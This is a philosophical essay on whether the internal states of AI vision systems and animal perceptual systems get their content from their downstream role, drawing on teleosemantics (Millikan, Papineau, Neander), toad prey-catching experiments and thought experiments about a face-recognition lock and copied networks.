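# Whether the internal states of AI vision systems can be individuated by their downstream role

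## What it means to sort a vision system's states by what they lead to

A face-recognition lock compares the image from its camera with a stored record of its owner's face and opens when the two are close enough. Suppose a lock opens three times in a day. In the morning, its owner stands in front of it. At noon, somebody holds up a photograph of the owner. In the evening, somebody bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded video of the owner into the lock's electronics. One can ask whether the lock was in the same internal state each time it opened.

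An internal state is a pattern of activity inside a system, such as the values of one layer of a neural network for one image. In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use "internal state" as a neutral term that leaves open whether the state represents anything. To individuate internal states is to decide when two of them count as the same kind. One long-standing idea is that they do if they have the same downstream role, meaning what each state causes, or is supposed to cause, in later processing, decisions and action. By that test the three openings of the lock look alike, though the owner may prefer a test that distinguishes her from a photograph.

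### From a face to an open door

Light reflects off the owner's face and passes through a lens to a sensor, which turns it into pixels, a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The encoder, a part of the vision network, then turns this image into a list of numbers for later parts to use. This list is the internal state of interest. A consumer, which is any part that uses a representation to do something, compares the list with the stored record and determines whether they match. If they do, a motor draws the bolt. In *Injection attack*, a conference talk on remote identity checks, Carta (2025) describes much the same chain for biometric systems in general: data capture, signal processing, matching, decision, and the device that acts on the decision.

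The network computes f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the array of pixels, h is the encoder, h(x) is the internal state, and g is everything downstream that turns the state into a decision. If two images give the same state (h(x₁) = h(x₂)), they must also give the same decision, as long as g has no other input. But different states can lead to the same decision. A lock's camera never captures exactly the same image of the owner twice, so a usable lock needs a g that maps many different states to the decision to open.

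Suppose, for illustration, that the encoder outputs only two numbers, where a real one outputs hundreds, and that the stored record is (0.90, 0.10). The consumer measures the straight-line distance from the state to the record and opens the bolt if the distance is below 0.30. The owner's face gives (0.88, 0.12), at a distance of about 0.03. The photograph gives (0.80, 0.25), at a distance of 0.18. A stranger might give (0.20, 0.70), at a distance of 0.92, and the bolt would stay shut. Suppose also that the evening's video is a copy of what the camera delivered in the morning. The encoder then receives the same pixels and computes the same list, (0.88, 0.12).

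An engineer can write the lock's g by hand, as a rule that measures a distance and compares it with a threshold. The encoder h instead depends on weights, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random and are set by training. In an image classifier, g usually has trained weights too. A training program shows the network an image, compares the output with the correct answer, and expresses the difference as a single number, the error E. For each weight w, it calculates how E would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers E. The new value is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many images. Since h affects the error only through g, the correction to any weight in h depends on what g does with h's output. So where engineers train the two parts together, downstream use shapes the encoder from the start. Landau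 and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a typical result for image classifiers, in which early layers may come to work as edge detectors while later layers become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

### Genuine, spoofed, injected and adversarial inputs

A genuine input comes through the sensor from the kind of thing the system is meant to detect, as when the owner's own face forms the image. A spoofed input comes from a stand-in placed before the sensor, such as the photograph. An injected input is image data fed into the system in place of the sensor's output. An adversarial input is an image altered so that the system misclassifies it, often by a change that people hardly notice. The term "adversarial" applies whether the altered image is printed and placed in front of the lens or fed in as data behind it.

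These definitions rely on causes, and the engineering standards do so only in part. ISO (2023), the international standards body, defines a "bona-fide presentation" as one made without the goal of interfering with the biometric system, and a "presentation attack" as one made with that goal. ISO acknowledges that automatic detection cannot infer intent. Intent is also irrelevant to questions about internal states, because a photograph sends the same light into the lens whether a child holds it up in play or a burglar holds it up. The standard covers only what people present to a properly working sensor, and excludes the connection between the sensor and the rest of the system, where injection happens. Carta notes that injection delivers the attacker's images with little or no loss of quality, whereas a screen held up to a camera leaves traces that current systems easily detect. An injected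 copy can therefore match a genuine input exactly, which a photograph generally cannot do.

### Content and the possibility of error

Calling the noon opening a mistake implies that the lock was in a state with a false content, roughly *the owner's face is here*, and not only that the bolt moved when the owner would have wanted it shut. A state's content is what it represents as being so, and it determines when the state is accurate. A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot could differ in truth on the same day.

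Many philosophers hold that a state which could never misrepresent would not represent anything. Smoke in a forest carries information about fire, but it cannot misrepresent, because if there is no fire, whatever is drifting through the trees does not mean fire in this sense. A theory of content has to explain how some physical states, unlike smoke, can misrepresent.

The simplest way of sorting a vision system's states by their causes leaves no room for mistakes. A causal theory of content holds that a state's content depends on what causes it, in some privileged class of cases. The crudest version privileges no cases, so a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes it. Suppose an image classifier has a state, H, that horses usually produce, and one night a cow produces it. We would normally say that the system mistook the cow for a horse,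 which requires H to mean *horse*. But on the crudest theory H means *horse or cow at night*, because that is what always causes it, and so H is accurate. The same reasoning removes every other apparent mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. It has since been called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

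Counting cases does not help, because the disjunction fits more of them. If H occurs 100 times, for 97 horses and three cows at night, *horse* fits 97 of the occurrences and *horse or cow at night* fits all of them. Assigning whichever content fits the most occurrences therefore selects the disjunction. Baker and colleagues make the point with a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responded in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, its activity would correctly represent *face or outlet*. Responding to an outlet counts as an error only relative to a task, such as recognising other people, for which outlets are no use.

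The length of the causal chain is also a problem. Horses cause H by way of light, an image on the sensor and an array of pixels, and each of these also causes H, so causation alone does not establish that H is about the horse. Similarly, if the lock's state means that the owner is present, both the photograph and (in the owner's absence) the video produce errors, but if it means only that the pixels have a certain pattern, the lock was right in all three cases.

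One way philosophers have tried to save the causal approach is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This rules out the cow seen at night but not the pixels, because even in good light every horse causes H through an array of pixels. Fodor also objected that even if H means *horse* by day, it is unclear why it should not mean *horse or cow* after dark, when conditions are different.

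Fodor's own repair appeals to dependence. He argued that cows cause H only because horses do, so if horses lost their power to cause H, cows would lose it too, but horses would keep theirs if cows lost theirs. This works rather well for cows but badly for cameras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories gives the argument for the senses, and it carries over to cameras. Suppose that horses cause H only through a single kind of pixel array. If we replaced the camera with one whose output was very different, horses would stop causing H, although the old array would still cause it. If we cut the link between that array and H, horses would stop causing H too. The link from horses to H therefore depends on the link from pixels to H, but not the reverse, so on Fodor's account H means the pixels. If many kinds of array cause H, the result is different but hardly better,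 because there may be no single link on which all the others depend, and then H would have no content.

A more popular repair appeals to function, the effect for which an item was selected, learned or designed. An item can fail to produce that effect, which makes room for error. If H has the function of occurring for horses, it occurs in error when a cow triggers it, however regularly cows do so. Function also determines what an item measures. The height of a column of mercury responds to both air pressure and temperature, and the same glass tube can be used as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, depending on its function. Theories that make content depend on function in this way are called teleosemantic. They differ over how much weight to give the producer, the part of a system that generates a representation, and the consumer, the part that uses it.

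Fodor raised an objection to functions that come from learning, and it applies to trained networks. If a cow had walked past in the dark on the last day of training, H would have occurred then too. One could therefore say that the system learned to respond to horses or cows at night, rather than that it learned to respond to horses and made a mistake with its first cow at night. One reply is that a night-time cow labelled "cow" would have raised the measured error and changed the weights. But if the training images included no such cow, this reply relies on a correction that training would have made but never did. The labels also record what a person meant the network to learn, and a theory that aims to explain meaning in purely physical terms cannot rely on a teacher's intentions. The objection does not defeat the functional approach, but it shows that "the network was trained to detect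 horses" is less precise than it sounds.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

A causal theory of perception, which concerns what makes an experience a seeing of some object, is easy to confuse with a causal theory of content, which concerns what a state represents. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, examined H. H. Price's formula that perceiving an object amounts to having a sense-datum, roughly an inner appearance, that the object causes. The case for a causal condition like this rests on examples such as one in PhilPapers' *The causal theory of perception*. A viewer seems to see a red ball at a certain spot, and there is one there, but an unnoticed mirror in front of it reflects a second, identical ball. The experience is accurate, but the viewer does not see the ball behind the mirror, because that ball did not cause the experience. *Censored Vision* extends the point to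 random mechanisms that happen to produce an experience matching the scene, and counts such experiences as hallucinations even though their content is true.

The same thing can happen with the lock if the owner is standing in front of the lens while the electronics receive the recorded video. If the state means that the owner is present, it is accurate, even though the lock has not detected her. So a spoofed or injected input need not cause a misrepresentation, and counting a system's false states would miss some of the cases in which someone fooled it.

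### By cause, by pattern or by role

The three openings are classified differently depending on what one takes to make two states the same. The table uses the invented numbers from above.

| Opening | Source of the image | State h(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | The owner's face | (0.88, 0.12) | Open |
| Noon | A photograph | (0.80, 0.25) | Open |
| Evening | Copied image data | (0.88, 0.12) | Open |

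Sorting these states by their causes gives three kinds. Sorting them by their own patterns gives two, because the morning and evening states are identical and the photograph's differs. Sorting them by downstream role puts them all in one kind.

Researchers use different methods to compare states by their causes, patterns and roles. For causes, they test whether a state depends statistically on something in the world. For patterns, they can use representational similarity analysis. They show two systems the same images, measure how much each system's internal states differ for every pair of images, and check whether the pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. For roles, Baker and colleagues point to "neural stitching", in which an experimenter feeds one network's activity at some layer into the later layers of another and measures how well the second network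 still performs. If performance barely drops, the two networks' states are compatible in their downstream role. Baker and colleagues decline to rank these approaches because, they argue, the approaches serve different research projects.

The approaches differ, though, in how well they handle error. Typing states by their causes alone brings back the problem of the cow. Typing them by pattern requires a tolerance, because two genuine images of one person almost never give exactly the same list of numbers, and the lists don't determine how close is close enough. In the lock, the consumer supplies that tolerance, 0.30. This favours typing by downstream role, but that approach has a drawback. It puts every state that opens the bolt into one class, even when the states differ in ways that some part of the lock could have used to tell paper from skin.

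### Same kind and same content

Discussions of downstream role combine two claims, that role settles which states are of the same kind and that it settles what states represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction for functionalism, which can be a theory of what mental states are or, separately, a theory of what gives them their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's identity depends on its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Sensory stimulation is upstream, so sorting states only by what they lead to is a narrower proposal than functionalism as defined there.

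A second lock shows how the two claims differ. Suppose a museum installs a physically identical device on a cabinet that should open for anyone who holds up a badge bearing a certain portrait. In both devices the state draws back a bolt, so on the first claim we can group the two states together and say nothing more. The second claim goes further, because if drawing back a bolt fixes a state's content, the two states must represent the same thing. But opening the house lock for a photograph seems to be an error, while the same photograph seems to be what the cabinet's device is there to detect. Anyone who wants role to settle content must therefore define role by more than the movement of a bolt.

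*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, the role of a variable in a suitable causal model of the computation captures a state's content well. Its example is a network that almost perfectly carries out a procedure for judging whether two shapes are the same. When the network departs from the procedure and mislabels a pair, it is natural to say that part of it misrepresents the shapes as being the same, and this misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label. However, the procedure sets the standard of correctness, and somebody has to choose which procedure the network counts as approximating. Landau and Keren instead hold that a representation's function depends on both its causal origin and the downstream parts that use it. They add that similarity of pattern between two networks cannot by itself show what either network represents.

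Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "what a state leads to", which can mean the state's dispositional role or its function. Its dispositional role is the set of downstream effects it would have, whatever its history. Its function is the effect that selection, learning or design put it there to produce, and it keeps that function even when it fails to produce that effect. Judged by disposition, the house lock made no errors all day, since each state drew the bolt just as a state in that range always would. If the state's function was to open the door for the owner, it succeeded in the morning and failed at noon and again in the evening. Philosophers still disagree about whether content needs this sort of history or whether present dispositions are enough.

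## What a toad's prey signal represents

A toad turns towards a passing beetle, takes aim and shoots out its tongue. It does the same for some things it cannot eat. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the animal's visual system represents when it does this. They usually write about frogs, while much of the laboratory work used the common toad, but the arguments apply to both. The case suits theories that tie content to function, because biologists have studied the animal's visual system closely. It also avoids one difficulty with trained networks, because nobody labelled examples for the toad.

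### Ewert's strips of card

From the 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert tested which visual features triggered prey-catching in toads. He placed a toad in a small cylindrical glass vessel and moved a strip of card around the outside, in a shade that stood out from the background. A hunting toad first turns to face its target, so a toad that followed the moving strip had to keep turning. Ewert measured prey-catching by the rate of turning.

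The most telling comparison used one strip in two orientations. When the strip moved in the direction of its long axis, as a worm crawls, the toads turned after it. When it stood at right angles to its path, they responded far less. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), who studied how frogs adjust their feeding movements to different prey, report that the toads perceived this "antiworm" as a threat. The strip had the same colour and area both times, so the difference came from how its shape lined up with its motion.

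Toads kept this preference at different speeds and when the strip moved towards or away from them, though retreating strips drew more responses than approaching ones. A small square, whose shape favours neither interpretation, attracted toads more when it moved in steps than when it moved smoothly at a corresponding speed, and one or two steps a second worked best. Toads also take distance into account, so they respond to an object's real size as well as its apparent size.

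Recordings from the toad's brain revealed cells with a similar preference. These cells, called T5(2), are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that processes visual input. They fire strongly for a wormlike strip and weakly for an antiwormlike one, whichever way the strip travels. Their activity is the obvious candidate for the internal state that philosophers argue about. We can call it the prey signal without deciding what it represents.

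Ewert proposed that the brain arrives at this preference by adding and subtracting. Some cells respond more the further an object extends along its path, while others reduce the response the further it extends across its path. As a made-up example, suppose the strength of the prey signal is 1 + L − 1.5W, where L is the object's extent along its path and W its extent across it, and the toad hunts only if the result is above zero. A strip 8 units long and 1 unit wide gives 7.5 when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, and −10 when it stands upright. A square with sides of 1 gives 0.5, a weak signal, and a square with sides of 8 gives −3.

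This rule does not depend on whether the object is nourishing. The strips of card were not nourishing, so one can ask whether Ewert's toads made a mistake each time they turned toward one.

### Content from the consumer's past successes

On Ruth Millikan's theory, they did. She set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the frog, and the same steps apply to the toad.

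The prey signal's producer is the toad's visual system, and its consumer is the prey-catching system, meaning the motor mechanisms that turn the body and shoot out the tongue. Millikan requires that natural selection or learning has fitted the two systems to work together.

For Millikan, the function of the signal's consumer, the prey-catching system, depends on why selection preserved it. Ancestral prey-catching systems had many effects, such as burning energy, and their movements may have attracted birds. But they spread because they fed toads, so supplying food is their function.

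One then looks at the occasions when ancestral systems supplied food, and asks how the signal had to correspond to the world for that to happen. The tongue came back with food because there was food where it landed. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, for the way a consumer did its job on the occasions that explain its survival, even if those occasions were rare. The signal's content is the condition it must correspond to for the consumer to succeed in the Normal way. For the toad, that condition is *there is food here now*.

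The words "here" and "now" matter because Millikan holds that a representation always belongs to a set of related ones. If a beetle is 40 degrees to the toad's left, the signal should make the toad turn 40 degrees left, and a beetle on the right should produce a different signal and a different turn. A single rule links every signal in the set to a state of the world, so a change in the signal corresponds to a change in what it represents. Millikan often uses the example of the honeybee's waggle dance, where the direction and length of the run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar.

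This derivation rules out several other contents. *There is a fly here* is too narrow, because beetles fed ancestral toads just as well. *There is something small, dark and moving here* describes features that helped toads find food, but swallowing a small, dark, moving thing that was not food did not benefit them. Light reflected from the fly does not feed a toad either, so Millikan can explain why the signal does not represent the links in the causal chain between the food and the toad. It is harder to say how far along the chain the represented thing lies for a driving system.

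The toad's success also depended on oxygen and gravity, but it would be odd if the signal represented those. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal are part of what it represents. There is plenty of oxygen whether or not the signal occurs, whereas food within reach of the tongue distinguishes the successful occasions from the others.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, reduces theories of this kind to three conditions. A state is a representation if it comes between a sender and a receiver, the sender's function is to produce it when a certain state of the world holds, and the receiver's function is to act in a certain way when it occurs. The relevant state of the world is whichever one explains why the receiver's response succeeded in the past. On this formulation, the receiver therefore determines the sender's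 function.

### Papineau and success semantics

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, states the idea more briefly. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B will cause E. For the toad, R is the prey signal, B is the snap of the tongue and E is getting food into the stomach. The snap achieves E if there is something edible where the tongue lands, so this is the condition C that the signal represents.

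Papineau's own example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes listeners run into the trees, which is a suitable response to a leopard. Another makes them look up, which suits an eagle, and a third makes them look down, which suits a snake. Papineau argues that a call means *eagle* if it leads listeners to respond in a way that suits an eagle, even if callers regularly give it for fast-moving clouds and low-flying aircraft.

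The formula comes from success semantics, an approach to belief that Frank Ramsey introduced in 1927 and J. T. Whyte took up in 1990. Roughly, a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desires behind the action. For example, a hungry person acts on a belief by walking to the fridge. If the walk will satisfy the hunger provided that there is food in the fridge, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

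This has two well-known difficulties. First, nobody acts on one belief alone, since the hungry person also needs a belief about where the fridge is. Papineau responds by applying the formula to whole sets of beliefs, then working out what each belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. Second, true beliefs do not guarantee success, which also depends on background conditions that the person may have no beliefs about. A toad largely avoids the first difficulty because one signal drives its response, but it still faces the second, since a snap at a fly can fail if the wind gusts or the tongue is injured. "Ensures" in Papineau's formula therefore has to mean something like "ensures, given the usual background", and it is not obvious how to make that precise.

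Papineau's account also explains how a signal can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a toad gains 20 units of energy by snapping at food and loses 1 by snapping at anything else. If food is present only 10 of every 100 times the signal occurs, the toad still gains a net 110 units (10 × 20 − 90 × 1). Selection would favour such a system, but only because of the 10 successes. Papineau makes this point about monkeys, whose false alarms waste effort and so cannot be what the alarm is for. The 90 failures therefore do not widen the signal's content to *food or something else*, as they would if content were determined by counting cases.

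A false representation can also lead to success by luck. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief that the stream had water is still false, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none. So a representation's truth depends on whether the world met the particular condition its function involves, and one good outcome does not make it true.

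### What the visual system responds to

Karen Neander agreed that content depends on evolved functions, but she thought this approach focused on the wrong part of the system. For sensory states, she looked to the function of the part that produces them. On her account, a sensory state represents whatever the visual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes it to do something else.

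Natural selection can favour a visual system only for dispositions that some ancestral visual systems had. The visual systems of ancestral toads and frogs were disposed to react to a certain combination of visible features, roughly being small, dark and moving. They were not disposed to react to nutritional value, which affects the light reaching the eye only through features like these. Selection favoured the reaction because things with these features were nutritious often enough. But for Neander, this explains why the disposition spread and is not part of the signal's content, which is roughly *something small, dark and moving*. Ewert's experiments suggest a more detailed content for toads, which would include how the object's shape is oriented relative to its motion.

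Neander argues that a toad that represents only small, dark, moving things can still be wrong, when something without those features produces the signal. This is a reply to the worry that such a toad would hardly ever be wrong. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. The made-up rule illustrates how this could happen. If damage removes the subtraction, the signal's strength becomes 1 + L, and the square with sides of 8 gives 9, the same as the wormlike strip now gives.

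Critics have also questioned whether causes can supply all the content that visual states seem to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green argued in 2017 that Neander's causal requirement gives the wrong result for motion. Under that requirement, visual states that seem to represent one thing moving from place to place would instead represent something in one place and then something in the next. Ganson objected in 2021 that some visual cues to distance are statistically related to it without being caused by it. Both points matter for a toad, since "moving" is part of the proposed content, and "small" has to mean small at some distance if the toad is responding to real size. Neander may be able to adjust the requirement, but the content she assigns is less straightforward than it looks.

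### A fly, a pellet and a looming object

Allen notes in *A Tale of Two Froggies* that there are scientifically established ways to get a frog to stick out its tongue. The table compares the theories for three triggers: a fly, a small dark pellet moving past the animal, and a large object looming over it. A healthy toad would normally avoid the looming object, so in that case we assume that brain damage causes the prey signal.

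| Cause of the prey signal | Millikan: *food here now* | Papineau: *something edible where the tongue will land* | Neander: *something small, dark and moving* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Moving pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Accurate |
| Large looming object | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The theories disagree only about the pellet, and Ewert's wormlike strips are the same kind of case. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the toads in the glass vessel were wrong every time they turned after a strip. On Neander's theory, they were right about the strip, even though wormlike things are usually prey and the strip was not.

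Each of the three theories treats the signal as the same state with the same content, whether a fly or a pellet causes it. The signal's dispositional role is also the same, because the toad turns and snaps in both cases. So we cannot tell from its present effects whether the toad is mistaken about the pellet. To settle that, each theory relies on a function with an evolutionary history, so a toad that came together by chance yesterday would be a problem for all of them. The theories disagree about whose function counts. The toad is wrong about the pellet if it is the consumer's, and right if it is the producer's.

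### Infected flies and a nearby crow

Millikan's method takes a signal's content to be the condition that explains past successes, and critics have complained that this includes too many conditions. A frog did not benefit from eating a diseased fly, or from eating a healthy one if a nearby crow then ate the frog. Hall raised cases like these in 1990, and in 1995 Neander argued that they commit Millikan to an absurdly specific content, such as *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, with a further condition for anything else that could have kept the meal from helping the frog.

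Papineau can block much of this by distinguishing what a part of the body is specifically for from the further benefits to which it contributes. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it still does that if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Similarly, a person's desire for water has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach stops the water from doing any good. By the same reasoning, the toad's prey-catching system is for getting food in, so an infected fly counts as a success for it, and what happens afterwards depends on other things, such as the immune system or the crow. Papineau takes this account of specific functions from Neander's own 1995 work.

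But the distinction can also exclude content that Papineau wants to keep. If we describe the prey-catching system's most immediate job as getting the target into the mouth, then a snap at a pellet succeeds too, and the content is only something like *a catchable thing here*. To keep *food* in the content, Papineau needs a reason to describe the job as getting food into the stomach rather than just getting the target into the mouth.

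Millikan's own reply appeals to the signal's producer, the visual system. She argues that the signal could have the very specific content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match uninfected food with no crow nearby. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carried information about infection and crows, and nothing there does. Martínez has criticised this reply in detail. One difficulty is that the toad's eye receives much the same light from a fly and from a suitable pellet, so it is not obvious that anything there carries information about food either.

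How well the reply works depends on how strictly one defines information. Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and certain background conditions, the probability of its being so is one. If the moving thing could be a pellet, nothing at the toad's eye carries the information that it is food. Millikan uses a looser notion. Suppose that 80 of every 100 small, dark, moving things in a toad's pond are food, and that 76 are uninfected food. If the light at the eye can carry information about food at 80 per cent, we need some further reason to deny that it carries information about uninfected food at 76 per cent. Perhaps the reason is that the visual system would process infected and uninfected flies in exactly the same way, but it would also process a fly and a good pellet in much the same way.

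The reply changes the consumer's role in the theory, because if content depends on what the producer can pick up, it no longer depends only on what the signal leads to. Millikan rejects many readers' interpretation of her early work, on which the consumer alone determines content and the producer matters only for whether a state is a representation at all. In her 2017 book, *Beyond Concepts*, she argues that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this adds a new condition to the original theory. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (Millikan 2024), she published "An Input Condition for Teleosemantics" in 2007, in reply to Nicholas Shea and Peter Godfrey-Smith, and "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" in *Mind and Language* in February 2024.

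### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski published a case that is harder for consumer-based theories to handle, about imaginary creatures called the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the red of the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu that climb the hill escape the snorf, which is the only reason the mutation spreads.

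Pietroski describes B as representing red and the kimu as wanting to see red things. On Millikan's theory, B cannot represent red, because seeing red did nothing to help the kimu survive. Their ancestors benefited because B coincided with places free of snorf, so B means something like *no snorf here*. But living kimu may never have encountered a snorf and might not recognise one if they did. In Pietroski's behavioural test, someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, and the kimu eagerly go and join them.

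Millikan accepts the consequence, arguing that we have to distinguish the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think of something as food, because nutritional value is invisible and cannot itself produce a perceptual state. Carolyn Price defended the same verdict in 2001, arguing that it makes better sense of what the kimu do, since wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. One can object that people do climb hills for the view, and that the purpose of assigning content to perceptual states may not be to make behaviour look reasonable.

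The flag test shows only that red triggers B even when snorf are present, which Millikan never denied. Ewert's strips likewise triggered the toad's prey signal with nothing edible present. A theorist who says that the toad represents food will call its response to the strip a mistake, and can say the same about the kimu's march towards the flag. Any theory that allows misrepresentation has to allow that what triggers a state can differ from what the state represents.

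Even so, the kimu are a more awkward case for Millikan than the toad. A toad eats the thing that triggered its signal, so *food* at least describes that object. The kimu benefit from where they end up when they go to look at red flowers, not from the flowers themselves, and nothing in a kimu's brain keeps track of snorf. Someone could reasonably accept *food* for the toad and reject *no snorf here* for the kimu, but Millikan's method produces both by the same steps. Neander's theory gives *red* for the kimu, which is what most people unfamiliar with teleosemantics would say.

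### Which content explains what the toad does

Intuitions about toads and kimu have not settled the matter, and Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, calls relying on them dubious. He proposes an empirical test instead and, like Neander, compares the contents that each theory assigns with those that scientific explanations of vision need. Mainstream theories of perception hold that a visual system first represents surface features, such as shape and motion, and represents properties that matter for survival only on that basis. Neander and Schulte both object that, on Millikan's theory, the animal, at least in simple cases, represents food without representing anything visible.

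A consumer-based theory may have an answer to this because, as Papineau points out, some parts of a visual system produce states for other parts to use, so a state's consumer need not be a muscle. He argues that an edge detector's output represents edges because the next mechanism treats it in a way that suits edges when building a representation of a whole object. The toad's brain seems to have similar stages, if Ewert was right that the prey signal results from adding and subtracting the activity of other cells. Those earlier cells could represent an object's extent along and across its path of motion, while the prey signal, which the motor system uses, could represent food. Neander would then be right about the early stages and Millikan about the late one.

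This compromise depends on dividing the brain into producers and consumers in a principled way. Godfrey-Smith has doubted that we can do this, because almost any neuron's firing could count as sending or receiving a signal. Artiga replies that neuroscientists already form and test hypotheses about which regions feed into which. For example, they disagree about whether one area of the human brain involved in face perception sends its output to another or the reverse, and they support their positions with evidence from patients with brain damage. This is encouraging, but it leaves much to be worked out for each animal.

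The scientific vocabulary also leaves open whether the signal represents *food* or *something small, dark and moving*. Physiologists describe the same cells as sensitive to the configuration of a stimulus and as involved in recognising prey, often within a few lines. In *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, Wang and Ewert suggest that habituation, the gradual loss of response to a recurring stimulus, may stop a toad from repeatedly approaching things that look like prey but are not, such as leaves in the wind or objects floating on water. This is naturally read as limiting mistakes, which fits *food* better, but Neander could say that habituation saves the toad from wasted effort over leaves that it represents accurately.

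The same experiments show a limit to sorting states by what they lead to. Wang and Ewert tested several wormlike patterns that were about equally good at setting off prey-catching at first. After a toad had habituated to one pattern, some of the others could revive its response. This sometimes worked in only one direction, so that A revived the response after habituation to B, but B did not revive it after habituation to A. The toad's visual system can therefore distinguish between patterns that it initially treats alike. A classification based on the first snap would group these patterns together, because the differences appear only in the toad's later behaviour.

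Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between the two standard contents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing theories cannot resolve the indeterminacy and proposes an "explanation-based" teleosemantics that he thinks can. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, offers a version he calls "causal-behavioral". Bergman (2021) notes that there is no consensus and considers accepting that states as simple as the frog's have no single determinate content. On that view, the question of whether the toad is wrong about a pellet may have no answer, but a brain-damaged frog would still be wrong about the experimenter's hand, since the hand is neither food nor small.

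## Whether two identical networks with different histories represent the same things

On theories that tie content to evolved functions, a toad that came together by chance yesterday would represent nothing when it snapped at a fly. Whether content depends on history in this way is also a question for neural networks, where it is less far-fetched because a trained network is little more than a list of weights that anyone with the file can copy.

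Suppose a company trains a network to recognise dogs and uses it to control a dog flap, a small door that should open only for dogs. When the camera faces a dog, one layer of the network enters a state, D, which makes a motor unlatch the flap. An engineer copies the weights into a second flap. A third flap uses weights from a random number generator that happen to match the original weights exactly. We can call these the trained network, the copy and the chance network. A fox walks up to each flap, each network enters D, and each flap opens.

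Most people would say the trained network mistook the fox for a dog. If the chance network made the same mistake, D must get its content from something other than history.

The chance network is extremely unlikely to arise in practice. A generator that set every bit at random would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁸⁰ of matching even a tiny network with 100 weights, each stored in 16 bits. The example is still useful because it holds everything except history fixed. The encoder and everything downstream of it are the same in all three flaps, so a given image produces the same state and the same decision in each.

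Identical weights also remove a difficulty in comparing networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that researchers can often match a trained network to a high-level algorithm only after a mathematical translation, such as rotating its state space, so a single neuron does not generally carry the content. Here, the same translation works for all three networks.

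No experiment on the networks themselves could therefore tell them apart. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe work by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes, separate classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When they edited the activity to correspond to a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed too. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the model represents the board. But a chance duplicate would give the same results, so if history matters to content, researchers also need to know where the weights came from.

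### Content from present dispositions

Functional role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986, offers a way to deny that history matters. It holds that a state's meaning depends on its role, which consists of what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Block's version has two factors, a role inside the head and a relation to things in the world. The three networks share the inner factor by construction, and if they receive images of the same street from the same kind of camera, their present relations to dogs and foxes are also the same.

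Robert Cummins's 1975 account of functions suits this approach. On his account, we explain how a system does something complicated by breaking the activity down into the contributions of its parts, and each part's function is its contribution. In the flap, D contributes by triggering the motor when certain images arrive. An engineer could establish this without knowing the network's origin, and would get the same answer for the chance network.

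This view has difficulty accounting for error. As with the house lock, D does nothing wrong if we judge it only by its dispositions, since it always occurs for foxes at dusk. The same problem arises downstream. If a damaged chip makes D hold the flap shut, then on this view D has lost its old role and acquired a new one, so we cannot say, as we would like to, that D should open the flap and is failing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if functions are a subset of an item's actual dispositions, the item cannot have a function that it lacks the disposition to perform.

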